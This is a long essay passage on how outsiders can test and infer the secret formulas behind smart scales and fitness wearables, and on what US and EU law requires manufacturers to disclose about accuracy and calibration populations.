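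Xiaomi advertises its newer S400 scale as measuring at two frequencies, with body fat data benchmarked against DXA. MiScale Exporter gets only one impedance from the scale, along with weight and heart rate, and puts them through a formula like the one for the older model. Its developer warns that the results may differ from those in Xiaomi's app. If the S400's own formula uses both frequencies, adjusting the coefficients can't make up for the missing impedance.

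Readiness scores are even harder to work out, because many compare last night with the wearer's own baseline. Suppose a score uses the average of the previous 14 nights. To test one input cleanly, the wearer would need two weeks of near-identical nights before each trial, and ten trials would take about five months. Even then, the wearer couldn't shorten a night's sleep without also affecting heart rate variability.

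The main obstacle to copying a neural network is the number of readings required. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small network with 2,225 adjustable numbers so closely that it agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of inputs, but they needed 11,125 queries, five for each adjustable number. At that rate, a network with 4,609 adjustable numbers would need about 23,000 weighings, or 16 days and nights at one a minute. The real figure would probably be higher, because each of their queries returned five precise probabilities, while a scale returns a rounded percentage. When a service reported only the predicted category, they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

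A tester can still learn something from a network by changing one input for one person, but the result may not hold for another person.

If a company does the calculation on its own servers, outsiders can still vary the inputs, as Tramèr and colleagues did with every model they attacked. But hobbyists can't find the formula in the phone app, and feeding in an artificial signal, as Brønd did, may require the company's cooperation. Neishabouri and colleagues note that ActiGraph's processing has gradually moved from the device to the company's cloud.

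An update can make any reconstruction out of date, wherever the calculation takes place. The forum user's age term describes the Withings formula as it was on one afternoon, so it may no longer apply.

### The people behind the coefficients

The forum user hoped to match commercial scales to published equations. A match would also reveal the calibration population if the equation's paper described it. This wouldn't work for a private equation, which has no paper.

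Outsiders can't tell from the coefficients alone how many people's data the company used to fit the equation. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of queries needed to copy a model doesn't depend on how much data was used to fit it. An outsider can recover an equation with five coefficients from five readings, whether the company fitted it to data from 50 people or 5 million.

An ordinary regression equation contains no individual's data, but the formulas of some rarer models do. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked one of these, kernel logistic regression, whose formula includes some of the examples used to train it. They had trained the model on handwritten digits, and their copy contained recognisable images of those digits.

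A 75-year-old woman with the fully recovered formula and her own impedance could calculate the scale's reading before stepping on it, but she still wouldn't know whether the company had ever measured anyone her age.

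## What can be learned from documents, users' experience and open algorithms?

Albert and Delano ruled out an ethnic adjustment in the Withings equation because the set-up screens never ask about ethnicity. Outsiders who know an equation's inputs can rule out any adjustment that would need other information.

Their conclusion is a little too broad, because a scale can receive information that nobody typed into the profile. The owner's country, the phone's language or a menu setting could all stand in for ethnicity. The forum user who switched between Withings' normal and Japanese formulas had found such a setting. If it worked as reported, someone who moved from Osaka to Chicago and changed the setting would see their body fat reading shift by 5 points, while a Japanese American who never changed it would get the normal formula. Region is a fair proxy for ancestry only in countries where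 nearly everyone has the same ancestry.

If a scale doesn't ask about ethnicity, it will give two people with the same profile, settings and electrical readings the same body fat figure, whatever their ethnicity. That doesn't prove the figure is wrong for either of them, since researchers disagree about whether body fat equations need to include ethnicity.

### Patents and marketing

Patents can fill in some of what the forms leave out. To get a patent, an inventor has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. A patent for a body fat scale may therefore list inputs, show the processing steps and even print a sample equation. But inventors usually try to cover as many versions as they can, and the company may never sell the version in the example. If a patent mentions ethnicity as an input, the company has considered using it, but its scale may not use it.

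Patents are most useful for planning other tests. For instance, if a patent's sample equation includes age squared, a tester knows not to expect the output to change in a straight line with age. Patents are less help with readiness and similar scores, because none of the ten major makers has disclosed its formula in a patent.

Marketing is good evidence of what a company promises, but not of how well the product works unless the reader can find the study behind the claim.

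### Atrial fibrillation

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to strokes, and some people have it without noticing. Many watches and fitness bands check for it by running the optical pulse signal through a proprietary algorithm. In *Race Correction and Algorithmic Bias in Atrial Fibrillation Wearable Technologies*, Merid and Volpe (2023) examined these devices using published trials, clinical guidelines, FDA files and a 2016 lawsuit in which customers alleged that two Fitbit models undercounted heart rate during exercise. They did not test any devices or see any of the algorithms.

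Merid and Volpe's main example is the Fitbit Heart Study, in which participants whose device reported an irregular rhythm wore an electrocardiogram patch for a week. They report that the patch found atrial fibrillation in 32% of these participants, and that device and patch detected it at the same time in 98.2%. The second figure presumably covers only people whose device raised the alarm again while they were wearing the patch, since the two percentages can't describe the same group. Atrial fibrillation comes and goes and may have stopped before the patch went on, so the 32% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the first alerts were false.

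Merid and Volpe point out that the study checked whether results were consistent across age groups but not across racial groups, a useful finding that any reader of the study can confirm. However, breaking down the 98.2% by race wouldn't have settled their main worry, that devices miss atrial fibrillation in black users. Suppose 100 light-skinned and 100 dark-skinned wearers have the condition, and a watch alerts 80 of the first group and 40 of the second. Every alert is right, but the watch misses 60 dark-skinned people, three times as many as the 20 light-skinned people it misses. To find missed cases, researchers would also have to put patches on people who had received no alert.

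Merid and Volpe call the sensors' weakness on dark skin a subtle form of race correction, the practice of adjusting a medical result according to the patient's race. Their examples include a kidney-function formula. Small studies had found that black participants excreted more creatinine, a waste product, so researchers applied a blanket correction to all black patients. Such corrections can make patients seem healthier than they are and delay their treatment, as could a watch that misses an irregular heart rhythm.

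The comparison fits the harm better than the cause. A hospital can remove a race correction from its formula, but a watch can fail on dark skin without using a race term, and its maker would need better sensors or more varied data. Merid and Volpe also call optical sensors "notoriously poor" on darker skin but give no figures for atrial fibrillation detection by skin tone, and tests of pulse rate have had mixed results. Their documents show a gap in the published testing but can't show how many cases the devices miss. Merid and Volpe note that proprietary algorithms make it hard to audit devices for unequal performance.

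### What owners notice

Delano had given a guest lecture about body fat equations that code sex as 1 or 0, but hadn't fully considered what this meant for trans and nonbinary people before Albert doubted the scale's reading. Their paper alternates between personal and technical passages. In the personal ones, each author describes, under their own name, what happened and what they made of it. The technical ones explain the physics, the regression and the published studies. For example, Albert's question about what gender has to do with body fat leads to an analysis of what "sex" stands for in the equations. They take this approach from transgender studies, particularly Susan Stryker, who argued for combining a speaker's bodily experience with specialised scholarship.

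In *Gendered by Design*, Cifor and Garcia (2020) studied their own experience using duoethnography, a method in which two researchers go through the same experience, record it separately and question each other about it. Their earlier conference paper, *Inscribing Gender*, describes the procedure. Both researchers wore a Jawbone UP3 fitness band day and night from May to October 2017. Each week they wrote diary entries that answered six recurring questions and covered a set topic. They then read each other's diaries, agreed on themes and sorted all 44 entries under headings such as "Women's Health" and "Genderless Universal User".

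The app asked for their gender before their name, height or weight, and offered only "male" and "female". One of them had entered "female" but hadn't uploaded a photo, and the app first showed her to the other as a man's silhouette. It also advised one of them to exercise through premenstrual syndrome, at a time unrelated to her cycle. She couldn't enter her cycle in the app, and it didn't connect to the app where she tracked it. Unless it was estimating her cycle from the band's sensors, it couldn't have timed the advice properly.

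The band's packaging read "One size fits most", but the band kept slipping on one researcher's narrow wrist and failed to record her sleep on some nights. A laboratory test could miss this problem if staff fastened the band before each measurement. The diary gives researchers a reason to check whether people with thinner wrists lose more data.

Gómez Ortega and Vincenzi (2025), in *Reconfiguring Our Data*, used the same method for six weeks with their Garmin watches. One of them has endometriosis, and when pain made her skip several runs, Garmin classified her training load as "recovery". A runner who had planned the rest would get the same label if her log were the same. For the other researcher, who has type 1 diabetes, a workout lasts from two and a half hours before she starts moving until an hour or two after she stops, because she has to manage her blood sugar throughout. Garmin records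 only the exercise.

### How much can two people show?

These studies each have only two participants, who are also the researchers. Cifor and Garcia's diary questions asked whether the device had given them gendered advice, and people are more likely to find what they are looking for. Cifor and Garcia reply that duoethnography is meant to examine experiences closely and in context, not to produce generalisable findings.

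They could have defended some of their findings more strongly. Everyone who installs the same version of an app sees the same gender menu, so a single user can establish that it has two options. But two users can't show how common a loose band is, because wrists vary. If one of two randomly chosen users has this problem, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all users who have it runs from about 1% to 99%. Finding no problem is also weak evidence, because if something affects one user in ten, there is only a 19% chance that at least one of two users will run into it.

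Their explanations need more evidence than their observations do. Neither enjoyed the app's three-day step-count "duel", which they attribute partly to having been "socialized as girls". But without any men in the study, they can't show that women dislike such contests more than men do. They also think the male silhouette probably reflects the designers' own identities, but they can't establish who designed the app from a diary about using it.

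### Northwestern's open algorithm

In Northwestern University's *More accurate fitness tracking for people with obesity* (2025), Nabil Alshurafa, who runs a laboratory there, recalls going to an exercise class with his mother-in-law, who has obesity. He says she worked harder than anyone else, but her numbers "barely registered" on the leaderboard. One class isn't enough to tell whether the tracker was at fault, but Kostrna and colleagues have since found that errors in calorie estimates grew with body fat on all four brands they tested.

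Alshurafa's team built its own algorithm, described in *Developing and comparing a new BMI inclusive energy expenditure algorithm* (Wei, Romano and colleagues, 2025). The team recruited 27 adults with a body mass index of at least 30 and lost one person's data to an equipment failure. The volunteers wore a Fossil smartwatch and a mask connected to a breath analyser, which provided the reference measurement. They did 12 activities for up to five minutes each, from lying down to a step test, with push-ups against a door instead of on the floor.

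The algorithm estimates energy use in metabolic equivalents, or METs. One MET is roughly the energy a person uses while sitting quietly, or about one kilocalorie per kilogram of body weight per hour. The software divides the motion data into short windows, and 60-second windows worked best. If a first model classifies the person as sedentary, the estimate is 1 MET. Otherwise, a second model estimates the METs from the strength and rhythm of the movement and the person's age, sex, height and weight. The researchers tested the algorithm on each volunteer in turn after training it on all the others.

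The typical error (root mean square) was 0.281 METs, compared with 0.317 for the best existing algorithm that used the same window length. For someone who weighs 100 kg, those errors equal about 28 and 32 kilocalories an hour. Wei and colleagues compared their algorithm with 11 others, using each one's own window length. Theirs had the lower error in ten cases, though one of those differences wasn't statistically significant. A hip-worn method that used 12.8-second windows did better.

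All 11 algorithms came from researchers, so the study doesn't show whether Northwestern's beats the ones that Apple or Fitbit uses. It is also unclear how much the new calibration population helped. Researchers had tested most of the older algorithms mainly on people without obesity, but Wei and colleagues write that they retrained these algorithms, using the same processing and cross-validation as for their own. If they also used the same volunteers, the comparison shows that the new method is better, but not that fitting it to people with obesity is the reason.

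Northwestern University's announcement of "over 95% accuracy in real-world situations" is misleading. The figure comes from a separate group of 25 people, 19 of whom provided usable data while going about their normal lives. They didn't wear the mask, so Wei and colleagues compared their algorithm's estimates with another algorithm's. For 95.03% of minutes, the difference fell within the limits of agreement. By design, those limits contain about 95% of the differences, however large they are, so a much worse algorithm could have achieved the same figure.

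These volunteers also wore a chest camera, which helped to explain many of the larger disagreements. Wei and colleagues' algorithm tended to give a lower estimate than the other algorithm when people walked with a phone held still against their ear, and a higher one when they sat scrolling. The researchers then compared both algorithms with standard energy values for the activities they saw on film. Their own algorithm had a slightly smaller error, 0.294 METs against 0.309. This is weak support, because one reason they chose the mask for the laboratory was that standard values may not suit people with obesity.

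Outsiders can check the laboratory results because the team has published its code and the *Wrist-Based Energy Expenditure Estimation In-lab Dataset* (2025), which contains the watch, hip-monitor and mask data for 26 people. The paper gives two totals for the laboratory recordings, 2,189 and 1,838 minutes, and two values for the main error, 0.281 and 0.289. Readers can run the code to check these figures, and can also add data from their own volunteers and refit the model.

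### The need for raw data

Anyone who can upload raw readings from their watch's accelerometer and its gyroscope, which senses rotation, can use the algorithm through Northwestern University's *WristMET Calculator*. A watch that exports only steps and calories doesn't provide the data the calculator needs. Wei and colleagues wrote an app for the Fossil watch to obtain their readings.

Researchers often prefer raw data. In *Wearable Sensors for Remote Health Monitoring and Intelligent Disease Management*, Fortune, Crenshaw and Sosnoff (2021) introduced eight studies, six of which applied the researchers' own algorithms to raw data. They explain that this makes the analysis more flexible and transparent, and easier to reuse on similar devices. In a seventh study, researchers wrote their own analysis of Fitbit's minute-by-minute step counts, but still relied on Fitbit's software to detect the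 steps.

Other signals can be harder to get than motion data, as Dobson and colleagues found with heart data, and many scales don't report the resistance values used in Kyle's equation. A company that shares raw data can also stop doing so in a later update.

Even with raw data, an open algorithm doesn't explain the maker's number. If a watch shows 400 kilocalories and Northwestern's calculator gives 300, the owner knows they disagree but not which is closer to the truth. The watch could be right, particularly during an activity that its software handles well. *Smartwatches with activity-specific tracking estimate energy expenditure with near lab-grade performance*, by Cho, Campillo Rodriguez and Slade, reports good results for outdoor walking but notes that earlier studies had found errors of 25% to 70%.

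The table matches each outside approach to the question it can answer.

| Approach | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | How large is the error in these volunteers? | The cause, and the error in other people |
| Input variation | How does the result change with age, sex or height? | Whether the result is accurate |
| Set-up forms and manuals | Which facts can't the equation use directly? | Proxies, and the weight of each input |
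| Patents | Which methods has the company considered? | Which one the product uses |
| Published studies and marketing | What does the company promise, and which tests are missing? | How the device would do in those tests |
| Personal narrative and paired self-study | What can go wrong, and what did the designers overlook? | How often it happens |
| Open algorithm | How well can a method with a known calibration population do? | How the maker's own algorithm works |

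## What does the law make manufacturers disclose, and should they disclose more?

Outsiders can test a device and read everything published about it, but only the manufacturer knows whose measurements it used to develop the equation. Neither US nor EU law requires makers of wellness products to disclose this to the public. Regulators ask for evidence about features with a medical purpose, but companies usually publish how well an algorithm performed, not how it works.

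### Clearance by comparison

In the United States, most medical devices that need a review before sale go through the 510(k) process. The company names a similar device that is already legally on the market, called the predicate, and tries to show that its own is "substantially equivalent". If the FDA agrees, it clears the device for sale and publishes a summary that the company wrote. Much of the technical detail stays confidential, because freedom-of-information law exempts trade secrets.

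The FDA cleared an early Withings smart scale, the WBS01, in September 2012. Innolitics (2012), a consultancy that republishes FDA documents, has the four-page summary. The applicant, the Chinese manufacturer Zhongshan Transtek Electronics, compared the Withings scale with a glass scale of its own. Both send a 50 kHz current from foot to foot through four electrodes, but the Withings scale adds Wi-Fi and leaves out the readings for water, bone and muscle. Transtek devotes much of the summary to explaining that the Wi-Fi can't disturb the measurement because it switches off when somebody steps on the scale.

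The summary lists the same four profile questions that Albert and Delano later found in the app. It contains no equation, no description of a calibration population and no comparison of the body fat reading with a laboratory method. The only tests it reports are bench tests of electrical safety and radio emissions. It also shows that Transtek made the scale, so the equation may have been Transtek's rather than Withings'.

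Fitbit then used the Withings scale as the predicate for its Aria. According to Innolitics' *ARIA WIFI SMART SCALE* (2014), Fitbit compared the two scales in 25 healthy men and 25 healthy women. It found no statistically significant difference, and the body fat readings differed by less than 8%. Fitbit doesn't say whether this means 8% of the reading or 8 percentage points. If the Withings scale showed 30%, the Aria could show between 27.6% and 32.4% in the first case and between 22% and 38% in the second.

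The significance test adds little, because an average gap of up to about 1 point between the scales would not have been statistically significant in a group of 50. This assumes that the differences between the scales had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, like the errors of the watch that Carrier's team tested.

Like Withings' later comparison with a Tanita scale, this comparison can't reveal errors that both devices share. Small differences can also add up. If each new scale may differ from its predicate by two points, the third in a line can differ from the first by four. Neither summary includes a laboratory comparison that would detect this.

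Fitbit intended the Aria for people aged 10 or over, whereas the Withings scale was for adults. The summary doesn't give the volunteers' ages, so a parent can't tell whether Fitbit tested the scale on any children.

The FDA expects human tests of some devices it reviews under the 510(k) process, including pulse oximeters, although Albert and Delano write that the process requires no clinical trials. The Withings scale did get through without one. Albert and Delano also blame weak oversight for the spread of black-box algorithms in consumer devices, but the FDA reviewed the Withings scale and its equation still stayed secret. A stricter review might have produced better evidence of accuracy, but it wouldn't have made the equation public unless the FDA had also changed its confidentiality rules.

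### The exemption for body fat scales

The FDA soon stopped reviewing such scales. It proposed the change in a draft that Registrar Corp, a compliance firm, dates to 1 August 2014. The draft covered 107 types of device, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. The final version, FDA's *Intent to Exempt Certain Unclassified, Class II, and Class I Reserved Medical Devices* (2015), exempts body composition analysers if their labels state that they aren't for diagnosing or treating any medical condition.

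The FDA immediately stopped expecting 510(k) applications for these devices, and it wrote the exemption for body composition analysers into its regulations in December 2019. eCFR's *§ 870.2770 Impedance plethysmograph* classes these analysers with instruments that estimate blood flow in the arms and legs. Albert and Delano mention only the 2014 plan, although the exemption was already law when they wrote in 2021.

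An exempt scale is still legally a medical device. Innolitics' *Analyzer, Body Composition, Exempt* lists it in class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes, and shows that the rules on good manufacturing practice still apply. The maker must also register the product, label it truthfully and report injuries, but none of these duties includes publishing an accuracy test.

The FDA exempted the devices on its list because it considered them "sufficiently well understood". That reason is more convincing for the electric current than for the number on the screen. Engineers can learn from other scales what a weak 50 kHz current does to a healthy adult, but not whether an undisclosed equation is accurate for a woman of 75.

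The two summaries contained little, so owners lost little information through the exemption. But they lost a public record of who made a scale, which earlier product it resembled and whether anyone had compared the two products on people.

### Wellness products and the WHOOP case

Many features of watches and rings avoid review in another way. Since 2016, US law has excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device, if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA treats low-risk hardware similarly. In *General Wellness* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on 6 January, the agency says it doesn't intend to examine whether such products are medical devices. Their makers may promise help with weight, fitness, stress, sleep or the flow of qi.

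Under the new guidance, a product can also estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen or blood glucose with a non-invasive sensor and still count as a wellness product, if it meets several conditions. For example, the maker can't present it as a way to diagnose a disease or as a substitute for a device that the FDA has cleared. The product can't prompt a specific medical action, or show values that "mimic those used clinically" unless they have been validated. One of the FDA's examples is a wristband that shows sleep, pulse and blood pressure to help the wearer judge recovery. It qualifies if its blood pressure values are validated.

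"Low risk" in this guidance mostly means a low risk of direct physical harm. For example, the FDA says a glucose monitor with tiny needles for people without diabetes isn't low-risk because the needles pierce the skin. The FDA calls inaccuracy a risk of exercise tracking, but it doesn't count this as a safety risk when the maker claims nothing about disease. It also warns that being covered by the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

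A maker needs validated blood pressure values to qualify for wellness status, but it loses that status if it advertises "clinical accuracy". A company with good test results could therefore have a legal reason not to disclose them. The validation condition doesn't apply to readiness scores, because there is no clinical readiness value for them to mimic.

The FDA had taken a much stricter view of blood pressure six months before the new guidance. WHOOP had begun showing users a daily blood pressure estimate based on heart rate and blood flow patterns during sleep, according to MedTech Dive. On 14 July 2025, the FDA warned the company that it was selling a medical device without authorization. The agency reasoned that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Gets FDA Warning on Blood Pressure Feature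 Marketing* (2025). WHOOP's founder, Will Ahmed, replied that the 2016 law exempted the feature. Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) noted in *Blood Pressure Rising* that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had said less than a month before the warning that he wanted all Americans to use wearables.

In its January guidance, the FDA abandoned the view that blood pressure is always medical. WHOOP also changed the feature and its labelling, and on 17 June 2026 the FDA closed the case, according to SGI Europe. The agency said it didn't intend to enforce the device rules against the modified version. This doesn't show that the original version would have been acceptable, or that either version is accurate. The dispute was mainly about what the number was for, and a company can win that argument without revealing how it calculates it.

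The FDA is warier of black boxes when the user is a doctor. On the same day in January, it issued guidance on software that helps clinicians make decisions. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) advised companies that the more of a "black box" their software is to clinicians, the greater the risk that the FDA will call it a medical device. No such test applies to a wristband, although its wearer is less likely than a doctor to recognize an implausible result.

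### What counts as "validated"?

Jessilyn Dunn, a biomedical engineer at Duke University who worked on Bent's study of heart rate sensors, criticized the new guidance with colleagues in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* on 23 June 2026. *When Does a Fitness Tracker Become a Medical Device?* (Martinez, 2026) summarizes their commentary. They are mainly concerned that makers can describe values as validated although the FDA hasn't specified what validation involves. The agency sets no minimum standards for study design or for the number and diversity of participants, and it doesn't require independent testing or publication.

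The FDA's guidance explains "validated" only with two examples in brackets, manufacturer testing and peer-reviewed clinical literature. This does not rule out a company testing a device on ten of its own staff and showing nobody else the results. If a wristband's errors varied between people by about 8 mm of mercury, the usual unit of blood pressure, a test of ten people would leave its average error uncertain by about 6 mm either way. Testing 85 people, the minimum in the main international standard for automatic cuffs, would reduce that uncertainty to less than 2 mm.

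Dunn also told Martinez that before the policy change, makers of devices with clinically relevant outputs had to work with the FDA to show that the measurements were valid. This fits the warning to WHOOP but doesn't describe the whole market, because watches with oximeters for general wellness were already reaching customers without FDA review.

Dunn also worries that people tend to recheck an abnormal reading with a cleared device but may accept a normal one. Apple tested its hypertension notification, which the FDA did review, on about 2,000 people. According to the published results, it alerted about 41% of those with hypertension and about 8% of those without. Suppose 1,000 people wear the watch and 300 of them have hypertension without knowing it. At those rates, the watch would alert 123 of the 300, along with 56 people who don't have the condition. The 56 can use a cuff to find out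 that they are fine, but the other 177 people with hypertension get no alert and may conclude that they don't have it.

Anyone can do this calculation because Apple published the percentages and described the participants, although it kept the algorithm secret. The maker of a wellness product doesn't have to publish such percentages or describe its participants. Withings sells products under both sets of rules. FDA (2025) lists two registered clinical trials in its entry for the company's BeamO electrocardiograph, which the agency cleared that November. A Withings scale that shows body fat and makes no medical claim needs neither a trial nor clearance.

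Dunn and her colleagues want minimum validation standards for wellness products with clinically relevant measurements, more openness about performance, and a clear notice when the FDA hasn't evaluated a measurement. The notice would be inexpensive and would correct a likely misunderstanding about FDA review, but buyers still wouldn't know whether the measurement was accurate. Validation standards would help with that, at least for blood pressure, but they would cover body fat percentage only if the FDA decided it was clinically relevant too.

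### What Europeans can ask for

European law gives owners stronger rights to their data, but not to the device's equation. Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has entitled users of connected products to the data they generate, free of charge and with the information needed to interpret it. Products that reach the market after 12 September 2026 must be designed to make the data accessible. The right covers raw signals and simple physical quantities such as temperature or acceleration. The Act's preamble excludes values that a company derives with complex proprietary algorithms, unless the company agrees to share them.

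This right would probably cover a smart scale's resistance reading of 500 ohms but not its body fat estimate of 30.7%. But the Act covers only data that the manufacturer designed the product to make retrievable. If a scale calculates body fat and then discards the resistance, its owner may have nothing to claim. Most very small manufacturers are exempt, and in exceptional cases a company can refuse to hand over data that would expose its trade secrets.

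The owner can get the body fat figure under another law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because it is personal health information. Using both laws, she might obtain the scale's input and output, but not the equation that turns one into the other.

Those pairs of numbers would be useful to researchers, though. If a few hundred owners pooled their resistances, profiles and body fat readings, a statistician could probably recover a simple equation without examining a scale. The Data Act may prevent this. It forbids users to develop a competing product with the data or to derive insights from them about the manufacturer's assets and production methods, and it is unclear whether an equation counts as an asset.

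The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The EU's highest court explained this right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had led to the result, and that handing over a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that a company might explain how far the result would have changed if the customer's data had been different.

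For a scale, that explanation could be one sentence, such as "entering 'man' instead of 'woman' lowers your reading by six points". The company would in effect be doing an input-variation test itself. However, the right applies only to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it doesn't cover a body fat reading on a bathroom scale. The right might apply if an insurer automatically set someone's premium from a readiness score. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it.

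Whether EU medical device law covers a product depends on the maker's stated purpose, much as it does under US law. The EU law's preamble explicitly excludes software for lifestyle and well-being. Manufacturers of medical devices must publish a summary of clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest-risk class, which doesn't include a typical watch feature.

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to a short list of sensitive uses and to products, including medical devices, that already need an outside assessment. A wellness score normally belongs to neither group. A body fat equation may not count as AI at all, since the European Commission's 2025 guidelines place some uses of linear regression outside the legal definition. The Act's disclosure rule is still a useful example to follow. Once the duties apply, suppliers of these high-risk systems will have to tell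 the organizations that use them how accurate the systems are, including, where appropriate, for specific groups of people.

### Is it legal to work out the equation?

Trade secret law doesn't stop an owner from testing a scale they bought. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act states that reverse engineering is not an "improper means" of learning a secret, and the EU's trade secrets directive allows people to observe, study, take apart and test a product on public sale. In both places, a contract can limit this. Many apps' terms of use forbid reverse engineering, and US courts have enforced such terms. EU law protects users more, because a licence can't stop a lawful user of a program from observing and testing how it works while running it.

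Copyright protects the maker's code, not the mathematical formula it carries out. Changing the age in a profile or putting resistors on the electrodes copies no code, but converting a phone app back into readable code, as the Xiaomi owners hoped to do, does. EU law allows this conversion for limited purposes, mainly to make another program work with the first or to correct errors. US courts have sometimes accepted it as fair use, as in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), but breaking a digital lock to reach the code can be a separate offence. Hobbyists take less legal risk if they publish a formula in code they wrote themselves than if they paste in the company's.

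These rules let companies keep their algorithms secret. The law protects those secrets against theft and broken promises of confidentiality, but it doesn't stop an owner from working them out by repeatedly testing the device, for example with a dumbbell, and recording the results.

### Six kinds of disclosure

Albert and Delano ask manufacturers to act without waiting for regulation. They want manufacturers to explain why the app asks about sex or gender, use clear words instead of pictures of trousers and skirts, and tell trans, nonbinary and intersex users how to get the best result. They also want manufacturers to state how precise the measurement is and what assumptions and constants it relies on, and to examine errors in subgroups and individuals. They ask manufacturers to release as much as possible about their equations and validation studies so that independent researchers can cross-validate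 them.

Some of these requests would burden a manufacturer very little, while others would expose information it paid to create. They are easier to compare when sorted by what each would let outsiders check and what it would reveal to competitors.

| Disclosure | What outsiders could check | What a competitor would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full equation | The effect of each input, and the error in any group with suitable data | A formula to copy |
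| Population table | Whether the calibration data included people like a given user | Very little |
| Errors by subgroup | How far off the readings are, and for whom | A standard to beat |
| Version log | Whether a jump in the readings coincides with an update | The timing of changes |
| Raw data | Sensor faults, and the results of other equations | Some knowledge of the sensor |
| Confidential audit | Only what the auditor reports | Nothing, if the auditor is discreet |

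Publishing the full equation would help researchers most. Suppose a hospital already has DXA results, height, weight and resistance readings from electrodes like the scale's for 200 women over 70. With the equation, it could calculate the scale's average error for these women in an afternoon, without buying the scale or scanning anyone again. It could also refit the equation for older women.

Companies can reasonably object that disclosure would let rivals use their research for free. If a maker spends $300 on each of 500 volunteers, its equation costs $150,000. That is 15 cents a scale for a company that sells a million, but $15 a scale for one that sells 10,000. The objection is therefore stronger for small firms. A patent wouldn't necessarily help, because US courts are reluctant to uphold patents on mathematical formulas.

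An equation fitted to one maker's electrodes may not suit another's, which limits the value of copying it. That limit matters less when several brands buy scales from the same factory, as they may do from a supplier like Transtek. Secrecy is also weak protection for a simple equation, because a competitor with a set of resistors could recover five coefficients in a day. Most owners and doctors never will, so secrecy hides the equation from customers more than from competitors. When a device uses eight electrodes and several frequencies, or a neural network, copying from the outside is much harder, and the company has more to lose by publishing. ActiGraph did publish its count algorithm, but it sells to researchers, who have more reason than ordinary shoppers to care about the method.

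Frequent updates are a poor reason not to disclose more. A version log needs only a date and a sentence about what changed for each update. If a company keeps its volunteers' raw readings and reference values, it can test each new version on that data without new scans and publish the errors the same day. It would still need new volunteers occasionally, because a test group becomes a less reliable check with reuse.

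The best argument against requiring manufacturers to disclose their formulas is that tested performance matters more. A 75-year-old woman needs to know how far off a scale usually is for women her age, not that its formula contains the coefficient 0.518. She couldn't work out that error from a neural network's thousands of parameters, and a published equation can also be wrong for her. The argument is largely right for any measurement that can be checked against a reference method, but it supports publishing errors by subgroup, which most manufacturers don't do, rather than nothing.

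A company could afford to produce a basic table of such errors. With two sexes, four age bands and 50 people in each of the eight groups, it would need 400 scans. If individual errors vary by 3.6 points, those scans would give each group's average error to within about 1 point. The company should also publish the spread of errors. A table like this can't cover every group, and a company could choose the groups that make its product look most accurate. The population table would show obvious gaps, and other researchers could fill them if they had the equation or the raw data.

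A confidential audit might suit companies with the most to protect. An independent laboratory or a regulator would see the equation, test it on data from imaginary people and report the results. It could find out whether a reading jumps when a user turns 50, or whether the calibration population matches the advertising. There is a legal precedent in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the court told companies that claim trade secrecy to show the information to a judge or data protection authority, who then decides how much the customer may see. Dobson and colleagues mention the related idea of data trusts, in which companies, researchers, clinicians and consumers share data under a binding agreement. But outsiders can't repeat a confidential audit, and an auditor who depends on manufacturers for business has a reason to be lenient.

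Albert and Delano expect some customers to think twice about buying a scale if its maker is honest about the errors, and suggest that such a company should reconsider its business model. But a company has good reason to hesitate if its competitors disclose nothing. If it prints "typical error: 4 percentage points" on the box, shoppers may instead buy a scale that is no better but carries no warning. Few shoppers know that there is an equation to ask about (Albert didn't), so they are unlikely to distrust a maker that gives no error figure, though in theory they should. A rule that applied to every maker would remove the honest company's disadvantage, which voluntary recommendations can't do.

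Disclosure priorities change for readiness scores because there is no reference method to check them against. A company's offer to be judged on performance is meaningless unless it first states what the score should predict. If it won't, a score of 71 means only that certain inputs were combined with certain weights, and users can't interpret it without knowing both.
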